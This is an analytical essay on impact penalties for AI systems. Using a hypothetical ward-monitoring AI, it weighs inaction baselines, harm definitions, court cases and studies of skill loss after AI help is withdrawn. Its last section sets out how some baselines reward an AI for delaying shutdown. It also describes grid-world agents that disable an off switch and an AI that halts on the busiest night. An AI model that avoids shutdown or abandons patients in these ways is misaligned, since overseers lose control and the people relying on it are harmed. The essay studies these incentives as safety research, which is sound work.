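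The charge for creating dependence also applies to bad outcomes, and people can lose a skill without suffering a bad outcome. If a fridge breaks, its owner can buy food from a shop, so it doesn't matter that she can't salt meat. Hospitals depend on electricity, but they keep generators in case the power fails. If a second monitoring system would reliably take over on the ward, stopping the AI might cause almost no harm, even if no nurse ever did another round.

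The kind of help people get also matters. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people who lost access to an AI did worse than people who had never used it, but not all assistance may have this effect. Huang and Vishnoi conclude from their model that the danger comes from a feedback loop. When an AI does better than people working alone, they delegate more and practise less, which increases the AI's advantage.

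In the model, if people delegate a fixed share of their work, their skill settles at a single level. With the feedback loop, they end up either fully skilled and delegating nothing or without skill and delegating everything, depending on where they start. At Δ = 2, the tipping point is delegating a third of the work if the AI and the person both have a skill of 0.5, but 11% if both have a skill of 0.8. A better AI can therefore make dependence more likely while its short-term results make people more confident in it. The percentages are only illustrative, because Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to show the general pattern and have not fitted it to data on real workers. But the pattern suggests that designers can limit dependence without making the AI less capable by breaking the loop, for example with a fixed amount of independent practice.

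The calculation for the ward also leaves out the harm from simultaneous outages at other hospitals. If the same supplier serves every hospital in a region, they may all lose their monitors on the same night, and none will be able to borrow nurses from the others.

Dependence does its other harm even if the AI never stops working. When staff would miss 2 emergencies without the AI, the hospital has good reason to drop any system that leaves them missing 3. Once staff depend on the AI and would miss 6 without it, the hospital will put up with a system that leaves them missing 5. The supplier can let its product get much worse, or raise the price, before the hospital would do better by switching it off.

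## Whether withdrawing relied-on help counts as causing harm

Counting people's losses against an AI when it stops helping them assumes that the AI helps to cause those losses. A supplier could say that the patients' illnesses cause the harm and that the AI has only stopped preventing it. The same dispute came up briefly in the comments on Vika's post about baselines, where adamShimi wrote that killing someone by not acting feels different from not killing someone by not acting, and asked whether impact measures make such judgements.

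Vika replied that they don't. She compares doing nothing to never being deployed. If nobody deploys an agent and someone dies in the meantime, the agent is not responsible for the death, and the death is not part of its impact. She also thought the word "killing" produced some of the intuition, because it suggests responsibility, and asked whether his question would remain without it.

Her answer is convincing for an AI that never helped anyone. If the hospital had never bought the AI, staff on the ward would miss 2 emergencies a night, and it would be odd to blame the AI for those. But staff miss 6 after the AI stops abruptly. The other 4 wouldn't have happened if the hospital had never bought it, so we can't excuse them by comparing with that case, whether or not we call it "killing". Her analogy therefore supports the initial inaction baseline but not the stepwise one.

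It is still unclear whether the AI caused those 4. The patients were already ill, and the hospital cut the night rounds. Philosophers have argued about similar bedside cases.

### When withdrawing aid kills and when it lets die

Many people think killing is harder to justify than letting die. You may leave one person dying at the roadside to reach two others in time, but you may not run someone over for the same purpose. Withdrawing aid is hard to classify because someone acts, for example by unplugging a machine, but the patient dies of an illness they already had.

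In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993), Jeff McMahan tried to distinguish withdrawals of aid that kill from those that let someone die. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005), a critique by philosophers at Gothenburg and Oxford, quotes his conditions. Someone who withdraws aid lets the other person die if he was the one providing the aid, if it is still in progress or has not yet begun to work, and if he did not cause the person's need for it. Aid is in progress while it requires more from the provider. Aid from a machine that runs by itself still counts as in progress if the machine keeps using the provider's resources.

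An AI that monitors a ward is giving aid in progress, because the monitoring takes work all night. If the AI also helped move beds closer to the nurses, that help would last after the AI left. An AI that had the beds moved back when it left would be removing finished help, which on McMahan's account is closer to killing.

It is harder to settle who owns the aid, because the AI monitors the patients, the supplier runs the computers, and the hospital pays. The patients' chances are the same whoever stops the system. If the supplier ends the service, it withdraws its own resources and so lets patients die. If an intruder shuts down the same system, he kills them, because he removes someone else's aid without permission. An AI that decided by itself to stop at midnight would be more like the intruder, since neither the computers nor the contract belongs to it. If the hospital had told it to stop,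 it would be acting on the hospital's behalf.

The AI also didn't make the patients ill, but they need it because the nurses' rounds were cut, and its reliability made the cut look sensible. Its share of the responsibility would be larger if it had recommended the cut. In his later book *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan considers someone who infects a person, keeps him alive and then disconnects him. According to *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, he classes the disconnection as letting die, but one that allows the earlier infection to become a killing. On the ward, most of the wrong would by this reasoning lie in the months when the rounds lapsed, which is also when a charge of creating dependence would apply.

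#### A body that adapts to its treatment

The critics describe a case that is closer to dependence. A machine gives a dying man a drug, and his body adapts to it so thoroughly that he will die of shock if the supply stops, before his disease can kill him. They conclude that switching off the machine causes his death, because it produces a new cause of death. (They think switching it off is permissible in their version, where the drug has turned out not to prolong his life.)

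The parallel with the ward is imperfect, because a patient there still dies of the heart condition she came in with, and the staff, rather than her body, have adapted. But the nurses would have protected her if the ward had never used the AI, and now they can't.

The critics also propose their own test, by which you let something happen if it would have happened even if you had made no decision, for instance because you were unconscious. By this test, a mother who doesn't feed her baby lets it die, however wrong that is, while someone who disconnects a patient from life support causes a death. They apply the test to Tony Bland, an English patient in a persistent vegetative state whose feeding tube doctors removed with the approval of the Law Lords. They argue that removing the tube caused his death, but that if the doctors had instead not replaced an empty nutrition bag, they would have let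 him die.

For software, this would make the answer depend on a technical detail. If the monitoring program runs until it executes a shutdown command, then stopping causes the missed emergencies. If the program has to renew its session every evening and one evening does not, then it only allows the emergencies to be missed. A programmer could change one arrangement into the other in an afternoon, and no patient would notice. It is hard to see why an impact penalty should treat them differently.

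McMahan's critics deny that the distinction between killing and letting die matters morally. They also suspect him of circular reasoning. If a withdrawal counts as letting die because the resources properly belong to the provider, then the classification already depends on a judgement about what the provider may do. Not everyone accepts this kind of criticism. Bronner (2018), in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, argues that "killing" has two senses, and that in the relevant one the usual view about doctors who withdraw treatment escapes the typical objections.

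In the abstract of *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan himself suggests that the intuitions behind the distinction between killing and letting die may be less well grounded than one could wish. In a passage from the paper's last page, reproduced in the online collection *doing and allowing*, he considers a choice between killing one person to save two and allowing the two to die. He finds it difficult to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than all the extra life lost.

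If he is right, a designer can penalize an abrupt stop without first proving that it is a killing. The designer still has a practical reason not to penalize changes that the AI had no part in, since penalizing them encourages the AI to interfere, as in the Sushi test. But that reason doesn't cover the 4 extra emergencies, because they happen only on a ward that has had the AI.

### Two failures of voluntary help in court

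Judges have had to decide what someone who volunteers help owes to the people who rely on it. In the federal appeals case *Erie R. Co. v. Stewart* (6th Cir. 1930), a train hit a gas company's truck at a busy street crossing in Cleveland and injured Stewart, a passenger. No law required a watchman at the crossing, but the railroad had long employed one. Stewart knew this and took the lack of a warning to mean that it was safe to cross. The railroad still employed the watchman, who was in his shanty or just outside it, but he gave no warning until it was too late, and the railroad did not explain why.

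The Sixth Circuit upheld the judgment in Stewart's favour. The railroad had led travellers to rely on its practice, so it could not deny that the practice created a duty. It had to take reasonable care that their reliance did not become "a trap", and it would be responsible if it performed the service negligently or stopped it without notice. The majority thought that a traveller who had never heard of the watchman probably couldn't treat his absence alone as negligence. Judge Tuttle agreed with the result but not with this limit, because he thought a railroad with a publicly known custom should expect any traveller to rely on it.

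In the Supreme Court case *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the help people relied on was a lighthouse. In October 1951, a tug ran aground on Chandeleur Island, near the mouth of the Mississippi, and seawater did $62,659.70 of damage to the fertilizer on the barge it was towing. The companies that sued alleged that the light had gone out because the Coast Guard had failed to examine its outdoor connections properly in September, and that nobody had since checked the light, repaired it or warned ships.

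The Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that it couldn't be liable for work that only governments do. The Court held that the Coast Guard did not have to provide a lighthouse, but once it had done so and ships relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working. It also had to take care to find out if the light failed, and then repair it or warn people. Four justices dissented, noting that the official list of lights had described this one as "unwatched". The majority sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the Coast Guard had been careless.

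Neither ruling obliges anyone to continue a service forever. The duty arises because people rely on the service, and a provider who wants to stop can meet it by giving warning. This distinguishes an abrupt stop on the ward from an orderly handback, and the hospital remains free to end the service.

But the warning has to give people time to adjust. A driver who learns that the watchman has gone can start looking both ways immediately. Nurses can't rebuild their night rounds in a few hours, so reasonable notice on the ward is closer to the 28 nights that a handback takes. Stopping without notice is worse still, because nurses can't tell a monitor that has failed silently from a quiet ward. A sleeping patient may not know that the AI exists. The nurses have relied on it on her behalf, and Tuttle's version of the duty covers that kind of reliance more easily than the majority's does.

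These cases give only limited support to a penalty for stopping, because they are about carelessness and who pays afterwards. Neither the railroad nor the Coast Guard had decided to end its service, and the Sixth Circuit's comments about abandoning a practice went further than the facts of its case required. But the rulings count against the view that someone who was free not to help can always stop without being responsible for what follows.

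### Formal definitions of harm

In 2022, two groups of researchers published mathematical definitions of harm with AI systems in mind. Both start from the idea that an action harms you if you would have been better off without it. Taken literally, this means Alice harms Bob whenever she decides not to give him a set of golf clubs, though most people would say she has only failed to benefit him. Both groups address this by adding a default for comparison, but they define it differently.

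#### A default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action. In simplified notation:

h = E[max(0, U_default − U_actual)]

U measures how well things turn out for the person, and E averages over what would have happened under the default, given what did happen. If Alice has no obligation to Bob, the default is to give him nothing, so keeping the golf clubs does no harm. But if she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for them, the default is to hand them over, so keeping them harms him.

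In their medical example, the formula distinguishes between two treatments with the same average survival rate. Half of the people with a certain disease die without treatment. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. The second cures 80% and kills 20%, but half of those it kills would have lived without it. With no treatment as the default, the first treatment's expected harm is zero and the second's is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

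Richens and colleagues then subtract the harm from the agent's objective, which becomes U − λh. This has the same form as an impact penalty that counts only losses and uses the default action as its baseline, except that the designer has to know U.

#### A default level of well-being

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default utility, a level of well-being that need not correspond to anything the agent could do. An action harms someone if it leaves her below that level and if taking it instead of some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. The definition determines whether an action caused harm, but not how much.

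The table applies both definitions to the ward, with U falling by 1 for each missed emergency. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, it shows the amount of harm, measured in extra missed emergencies per night. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, it shows whether there is harm, assuming the AI could have kept running properly.

| Default | Abrupt stop, Richens | Handback, Richens | Abrupt stop, Beckers | Handback, Beckers |
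|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt stop (6 missed) | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Orderly handback (3 missed) | 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Never had the AI (2 missed) | 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| AI runs properly (1 missed) | 5 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

The first row matches the stepwise baseline, because under the first definition an agent that takes the default action never does harm. The third row fits that definition less well than the other rows do, because on its last night the AI cannot choose never to have come. To make it fit, the designer would have to treat the AI's whole period of service as a single action.

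Beckers and colleagues object to default actions for a related reason. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than her illness. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor has done no harm, which seems wrong. Likewise, suppose the ward's contract says that the AI switches off on 31 December. If switching off as scheduled is the default action, the stop does no harm even if staff miss 6 emergencies that night. If harm is instead measured against a default utility set at 2 missed emergencies, the stop does harm because staff missed more than 2.

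#### Which alternatives to include

The verdict depends on which options the model includes, as well as on the choice of default. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path and will hit it in 8 seconds. Its rules allow the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so it doesn't alert him and instead steers into a safety fence, which injures him. Doing nothing would have injured him more. The manufacturer can say that the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, a term Beckers and colleagues reserve for cases where the alternative would not have turned out worse. Bob says he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes an alert as a third option, the car strictly harmed him.

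A supplier could make the manufacturer's argument about the ward. Suppose a fault develops, and staff would miss 8 emergencies a night if the AI kept running. If the AI can only run or halt, halting is better and does no strict harm. If it could also have warned the nurses and handed over to them, and they would then have missed 3, halting without warning is strictly harmful. Halting should still be compared with a handover even if the supplier left that option out of the software.

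Both groups also deal with harms that something else would have caused anyway. Suppose the AI stops at midnight, and a power failure would have stopped it one minute later. Staff miss 6 emergencies either way, so comparing the outcomes shows no harm from the AI's decision. The power failure didn't actually stop the AI, because it was already off. Beckers and colleagues hold that fact fixed and ask what would have happened if the AI had not stopped itself. It would have kept running, so its decision was the cause. Richens and colleagues handle such cases by counting only the direct effect of an action. A penalty that uses continued running as its baseline would miss this harm, because the predicted baseline also includes 6 missed emergencies. Missing it matters more in an inquiry into what went wrong than in a penalty, since the AI couldn't have saved anyone by choosing differently.

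### Choosing the default

Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing a default, and they think reasonable people can disagree about it. In their examples, the default is often what people expect. A professional golfer who has bought his caddy new clubs every season harms him by not buying them this year. A diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, but not in parts of Europe where nobody expects one.

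On the ward, staff expect the AI to work, so this reasoning gives a default of 1 missed emergency, like the expected-behaviour baseline. But unlike a caddy without new clubs, the ward is worse off than if it had never had the help. A default of 1 includes both the lost benefit and the harm from dependence, while a default of 2 includes only the harm from dependence. The default of 1 seems fair if the hospital has paid for next month's service, as Bob had paid for his clubs, but it is harder to defend if a free trial has run out.

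People who agree on every number could also disagree about how much responsibility the hospital bears. It cut the rounds and presumably saved money by doing so. If the AI or its supplier is held responsible for all 4 extra emergencies, the hospital has less reason to keep its nurses in practice. If the hospital is held responsible for all of them, the supplier has little reason to offer a proper handback.

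A designer can set a penalty without settling that division. The penalty is meant to influence what the AI does, and an AI that can warn the nurses should have a reason to, even if the hospital was foolish to rely on it so heavily. The argument for penalizing an abrupt, unannounced stop is therefore fairly strong, provided the AI could have given notice. Whether to penalize an orderly handback is a much closer question. The two courts would probably have been satisfied with adequate notice, but staff would still miss 1 more emergency a night than if the AI had never come, and that counts as harm under a default of 2. A default of 3 would remove the penalty but leave patients to bear the loss.

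## What people lose when a system they rely on stops

The ward figures, 4 extra missed emergencies after an abrupt stop and 1 after a handback, are invented. The argument against the stepwise baseline depends on a ward doing worse after its AI stops than a ward that never had one. If real people lose only the help itself when a system stops, the two wards would do equally well from then on, and the designer's choice of inaction baseline would matter much less.

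To measure how much worse off people are after losing a system than if they had never had it, researchers have to compare people who lost it with people who never had it. Comparing the same people before and after the loss is not enough, because any drop in how well they do may be no more than the lost benefit.

### Students who lose a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) compared three ways of practising maths among nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. The researchers assigned each of about fifty classes to one of the three. Some classes had only their books and notes. Some also had a chat program built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had a tutor built on the same model, which worked from solutions and common mistakes that teachers had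 supplied and gave hints instead of answers. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised it, and then they took an exam without books or laptops.

Students with the plain chatbot did 48% better in practice than students with books, then 17% worse in the exam, which they took without it. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students who never had a chatbot averaged 0.321 in the exam on a scale from 0 to 1, and those who had lost the plain chatbot scored 0.054 less. The standard error is 0.022, so the real loss could plausibly be about 3% to 30%. Students who had lost the hint-giving tutor scored 0.004 less, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss, although a loss of up to 9% would also fit the data.

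The chatbot's answers to the practice problems were right only about half the time, but Bastani and colleagues don't think its mistakes were the main cause. They think students asked it for the answers instead of working the problems out. The students also misjudged the effect. Those who had used the plain chatbot did not believe they had learned less, and those who had used the hint-giving tutor wrongly believed they had done better in the exam. This is a problem for any baseline that relies on asking people how well they would cope alone, as one of Kosoy's schemes does.

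These students had failed to learn a skill rather than lost one. The definition of dependence treats the two alike, but a nurse who did night rounds for ten years has experience to draw on that a teenager new to combinatorics lacks.

The experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* look more like an abrupt stop. The researchers recruited 1,222 people online and gave a randomly chosen group a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solution to each problem. After several problems they took the assistant away without warning, and everyone worked on three more alone.

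In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had lost the assistant solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while people who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%. But part of that gap probably comes from whom the researchers excluded. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, a test that people with the assistant could pass by copying. They also dropped people who failed an attention check. Together, these exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only 6 of the 191 with the assistant, which left the comparison group with the people who were better at fractions.

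The second experiment tested everyone before the assistant appeared, which fixed the problem. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%.

Most people in the second experiment said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as those who never had the assistant. People chose how to use the assistant, so this doesn't prove that asking for answers lowered their scores, but the groups had done about equally well on the test at the start.

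The participants used the assistant for only 10 to 15 minutes, and nobody tested them again. They also earned nothing extra for correct answers, so some of the gap may come from people deciding that fractions weren't worth the effort without the assistant. A nurse with a patient in trouble has more reason to persist.

Two other experiments from 2026 found no such loss. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) compares 111 people who had an AI's help in one round of a task with 100 who had none. With help, people finished the round holding 27.3 of 64 discs on average, against 21.5 without. In rounds without help, people who had used the AI earlier did not do reliably better than those who hadn't. People who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it, but that could be because less skilled people relied on it more. As in Turkey, people who had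 been helped were too optimistic. After working alone, they rated their own success higher than those who had never had help.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 Middlebury College students up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. They allowed a randomly chosen group to use any AI tool, and about two-thirds of that group did. On a test taken without AI straight afterward, the group allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the other students. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead.

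For tests taken without the AI, the results so far are:

| Experiment | Help before the test | When the test took place | Score compared with people who never had the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani, plain chatbot | Practice period in class | Same session | 5 points lower out of 100 |
| Bastani, hint-giving tutor | Practice period in class | Same session | No clear difference |
| *AI Assistance*, first fractions test | 12 problems | Immediately | 17 points lower, probably overstated |
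| *AI Assistance*, second fractions test | 11 problems | Immediately | 6 points lower |
| *AI Assistance*, reading | 5 problems | Immediately | 13 points lower |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes of study | A week later | 5 points higher |

Contractor and Reyes compare their result with 22 estimates from 13 randomized experiments, which average a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The loss in Turkey is 0.19. They observe that losses often come from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains from settings where it coached the learner. The average is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots, because many of the experiments tested systems adapted for teaching.

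Their own students had an ordinary chatbot and still gained, which they attribute to how the students used it. The most common use was asking it to explain concepts. About a third of those who used it had it do the work for them, and the improvement in their essays disappeared when they had to write alone.

On this evidence, help from an AI doesn't by itself make people dependent. The monitor on the ward is more like the cases where people lost skill, because it replaces the rounds that keep nurses in practice. It might do less harm if it showed its reading only after the nurse had given her own judgement. But none of these experiments followed anyone for longer than a school term or tested experienced workers on their own jobs.

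### Doctors who work without the software

Colonoscopy provides better evidence about experienced people. A doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor watches. Clinics record how often a doctor finds adenomas, so researchers can see whether that rate changes when the doctor works without the software.

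In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked back at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced AI software and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the doctors would have maintained their earlier rate had the software not been introduced, about 6 in every 100 patients in the later period went home with an adenoma that the same doctors would previously have found.

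The study compares an earlier period with a later one rather than two randomly chosen groups, so something other than AI may explain the drop. Three months is short enough for a change of season, or a change in who came for an examination, to shift the rate. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, urged caution because factors other than AI might have influenced the result. The drop remained after a statistical adjustment for some differences between the patients, but an adjustment can only account for differences that were recorded.

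The doctors were also still using the software on other patients during the same months. The study shows how they worked when it was off some of the time, which is closer to a ward's practice night than to a shutdown.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did take the software away. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed colonoscopies in three phases, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers analysed 5,013 procedures and counted those in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

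| Doctors | Before the software | With it | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. If that is right, stopping the software caused almost no loss at these clinics, and an abrupt stop would carry no penalty under either inaction baseline.

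This result does not rule out a loss of skill, though. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends down to an odds ratio of 0.76. That would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23% in the share of procedures that found polyps, and this drop of roughly 5 points is close to what Budzyń and colleagues found with a different measure. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, one of them only 14. The inexperienced doctors were also still learning. Their first-phase procedures took place on average about 7 months into the study and their last-phase ones about 24 months in, so any skill they lost by relying on the software could be hidden by what they gained from experience.

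Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right if doctors get worse at unaided detection while they alternate between working with and without the software, then recover after it is gone. I think it is also possible that the software never helped the experienced doctors, so they had no reason to rely on it.

A Japanese team led by Okumura followed doctors for three years and found that their detection rates without the software did not decline. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years anyway. All of these studies lack a group of similar doctors who did not have the software during the same months. Hospitals could create one by introducing the software at different clinics on randomly chosen dates, and could study the effects of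 stopping by removing it in the same way.

### Drivers who share control

A driver can get worse at stopping a car without forgetting how to drive. In *Shared control impairs cognitive control*, Bissett, Achyutuni and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly people stop an action that has become inappropriate, using a task with some features of a partly automated car. An AI often stopped for the person but sometimes did not. People who shared control with the AI were significantly slower to stop, even when it didn't intervene. A related preprint, *Sharing control with a machine impairs human response inhibition*, reports the same kind of impairment in 40 people. A laboratory task like this can show that sharing control impairs stopping, but not how many more crashes there would be on a road.

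This loss has a different cause from the loss of skill in a classroom. The driver is slow because she expects the machine to act, so telling her in time that it won't may be enough. Similarly, some of the 6 emergencies on the ward would be missed because nobody knew the monitor had gone silent, and a warning would prevent those misses the same night. Others would be missed because the hospital no longer does rounds, and restoring them would take weeks.

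Shipman (2025), in *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer*, describes a study in which prompts from the car were good at getting drivers to pay attention and take over when necessary, but had little or no effect on drivers who were deeply distracted. That limit fits the rule in UN Regulation 157 that the car's displays must suspend other activities when the car asks the driver to take over.

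Research on automated driving often reports takeover time, the number of seconds between the car's request that the driver take over and the driver's response. Takeover time is useful for deciding how early a car should make the request, but it doesn't measure how much worse off drivers are when the automation stops than if they had never had it. A driver who never had the automation would already be steering, so she has no takeover time to compare. Researchers would have to compare how often drivers in each situation hit the same obstacle.

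### When a company withdraws a model

AI companies also withdraw systems from people who use them every day. In August 2025, OpenAI removed the GPT-4o model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. After complaints, it restored access for paying subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice.

Some users complained about disruption to their work and others about losing something like a companion. These are different losses. Suppose a translator has spent months refining her instructions for the old model, and they work badly with the new one. She loses some hours rewriting them, but she has a replacement from the first day, so her loss is small and brief. She may soon be working faster than if she had never used either model.

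Suppose a man has talked to the model every evening for a year. If he misses the old model's manner, a replacement that translates equally well won't help him. He could not have missed a model that never existed, so all of his distress counts as harm from stopping it, whereas only part of the translator's lost output does. If he has also let his friendships lapse, he has less to fall back on, much like the ward without its rounds. Two weeks may be far too short to rebuild those friendships, even if it is plenty of time to rewrite instructions.

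A deviation measure that counts only finished work would miss harm to a user's wellbeing. The number of complaints is also a poor measure, because people who adjusted easily had little reason to write in. A proper study would follow users who lost the model, compare them with similar people who had never used it, and record work and wellbeing separately.

### The size of the loss, the recovery time and the effect of warning

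To predict how much harm an abrupt stop would do, an AI needs to estimate how much people would lose, how long they would take to recover, and how much of the loss a warning would prevent.

The size of the loss is the best studied of these, and it ranges from nothing, or even a lasting gain, to a substantial loss. It also depends on what the designer counts. The Turkish students who lost the plain chatbot earned 17% fewer marks, but they dropped only 8% more marks than the others, because everybody found the exam hard. In the reading experiment, the solve rate of people who lost the assistant was 13 percentage points lower, and their share of wrong or skipped answers more than doubled, from 11% to 24%. The ward's loss is also measured in failures, which triple from 2 to 6 after an abrupt stop. None of the studies found a loss that large.

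However, these studies all measured what individuals can do. Much of the ward's loss comes from the rota the hospital abandoned and the nurses it moved elsewhere, just as much of the clinic's loss came from an index that nobody kept up. A doctor in Norway who lost the software still had her camera, her appointment list and her colleagues. The studies don't measure the loss to an organization that has rearranged itself around an AI, which could be much larger than any loss found in a test of individual skill.

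Recovery time makes at least as much difference. If staff miss 4 extra emergencies a night for 90 nights, the total is 360. If they improve steadily to normal over that period, it is about 180. If they are back to normal after a week, it is 28 at most. None of these studies tracked a loss until it disappeared. The fractions and reading experiments ended minutes after the assistant was removed, and Bastani and colleagues gave each exam in the same session as the practice. Contractor and Reyes tested people a week later, but they were tracking a gain. Pedersen and colleagues pooled all the procedures each doctor performed after the removal, so their average could conceal a bad first two weeks. *The enrichment paradox* predicts a slow recovery, but that prediction still comes only from a mathematical model.

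On the ward, the difference between 6 missed emergencies and 3 is the effect of warning, which none of the withdrawal experiments measured. In the fractions and reading experiments, everyone who lost the assistant lost it without warning. The Turkish students could expect an exam without the chatbot, at least after the first session, and the exam counted toward their grades, but those with the plain chatbot still did worse on average. Knowing that help will end may do little good unless people also change how they use it. The driving study covers warnings that work within moments, so it is no guide to the effect of a month's notice.

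Researchers could measure all of this by randomly assigning people to never have the AI, to lose it without notice, or to lose it after a month's notice, then testing each group weekly until their scores match. A hospital could learn something similar from its practice nights by announcing some a month ahead and others the same evening. The monitor would keep running silently in case the nurses missed something.

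## Whether counting the cost of stopping makes an AI harder to switch off

A hospital has to be able to take its AI off duty, whether for a practice night or because staff suspect a fault. The repairs to the baseline could make this harder. If an abrupt stop counts as impact, the AI scores better by staying on than by stopping. This is the main objection to counting the cost of stopping.

### How a baseline can favour staying on

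In the comments on Vika's post, adamShimi suggested comparing every option with the present state of the world, so that a dead pedestrian would count as a bigger change than a braking car. Alexander Turner liked this baseline, but thought it led to "pretty heavy shutdown avoidance incentives". adamShimi was puzzled, because letting itself be shut down seemed to him the lowest-impact thing an agent could do. Turner replied that the agent is on now and could stay on. Attainable utility measures how well the agent could pursue other goals, and an agent that is off can't pursue any, so accepting shutdown counts as an enormous change.

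The ward's AI has the same incentive, but for a different reason. Its measure counts missed emergencies rather than the AI's abilities. Staff miss 1 emergency a night now and would miss 6 if the AI stopped abruptly. With the present state as the baseline, stopping carries a penalty of 5 points and continuing carries none. The table compares this with the other baselines, at a penalty weight of 1. The handback rows describe a night after the handback would have finished.

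| Baseline and measure | Stops abruptly | Keeps running properly | The penalty favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present state, either measure | 5 | 0 | Delay, by 5 |
| Initial inaction, loss-only | 4 | 0 | Delay, by 4 |
| Initial inaction, symmetric | 4 | 1 | Delay, by 3 |
| Handback, loss-only | 3 | 0 | Delay, by 3 |
| Handback, symmetric | 3 | 2 | Delay, by 1 |
| Stepwise inaction, loss-only | 0 | 0 | Neither |
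| Stepwise inaction, symmetric | 0 | 5 | Stopping, by 5 |

Every baseline that penalizes the AI for abandoning patients also favours delay, and this incentive grows as staff depend more on the AI. If staff would miss 12 emergencies after an abrupt stop and 5 after a handback, the loss-only handback baseline favours delay by 7 points instead of 3.

Most of the AI's incentive to stay on comes from its task reward rather than the impact penalty. If it earns 10 points for each night on duty, it gains 10 by delaying a stop for one night, even with no impact penalty. A penalty that uses the handback baseline raises the gain to 13.

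The AI also relies on its own predictions, which may be wrong. Suppose a fault causes staff to miss 8 emergencies a night while the AI runs, but the AI still predicts that they will miss only 1. It will then expect stopping to do harm when stopping would help, and people most need an off switch in cases like this.

Turner and colleagues had already considered in 2019 that an AI might avoid shutdown, which is why their measure counts gains as well as losses. Suppose a factory robot predicts that people will switch it off unless it hides. Hiding leaves it better able to pursue its other goals than being off would. A measure that counted only losses would leave out that gain, so the robot could hide without penalty, whereas their measure counts the gain as impact.

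One test used a grid world called Correction, where the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off switch. Reaching a goal square earns 1 point, but the agent can't get there in time unless it disables the switch. Agents that planned ahead using either inaction baseline left the switch alone when the measure was symmetric, counting both gains and losses. Agents with a loss-only measure or a starting-state baseline disabled it.

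The successful agents also needed inaction rollouts. For example, if a goal gives 1 point for every step the agent is on, and each step counts for 0.996 of the one before, disabling the switch at step 1 makes the goal worth 250 points. Without a rollout, waiting is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at step 2, so the penalty for disabling is only 1. In a rollout, the agent keeps waiting and ends up off, so the penalty is far larger.

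The ward's designer faces a conflict because the loss-only measure gave the most sensible penalties for patients but failed the off-switch test. One possible compromise is to count gains and losses in the AI's own abilities equally, but count only losses for patients. The AI would then lose points for evading a shutdown but not for preventing emergencies, though this combination would need its own test.

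### The danger of a free stop

If stopping carried no penalty, the penalty would not give the AI another reason to avoid shutdown, but the AI could stop at a terrible time. With the stepwise baseline and a symmetric measure, it might even choose the busiest night. With a penalty weight of 1.5, an AI that prevents 5 missed emergencies on an ordinary night earns 10 points and loses 1.5 × 5 = 7.5, so it works. On a night with twice as many emergencies, staff would miss 12 without it and 2 with it. Working would still earn 10 points but lose 1.5 × 10 = 15, so it stops.

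In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) uses the emergency button on an escalator to show that a stop can fail in two opposite ways. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. Someone can also press the button without cause, and the sudden halt can injure riders.

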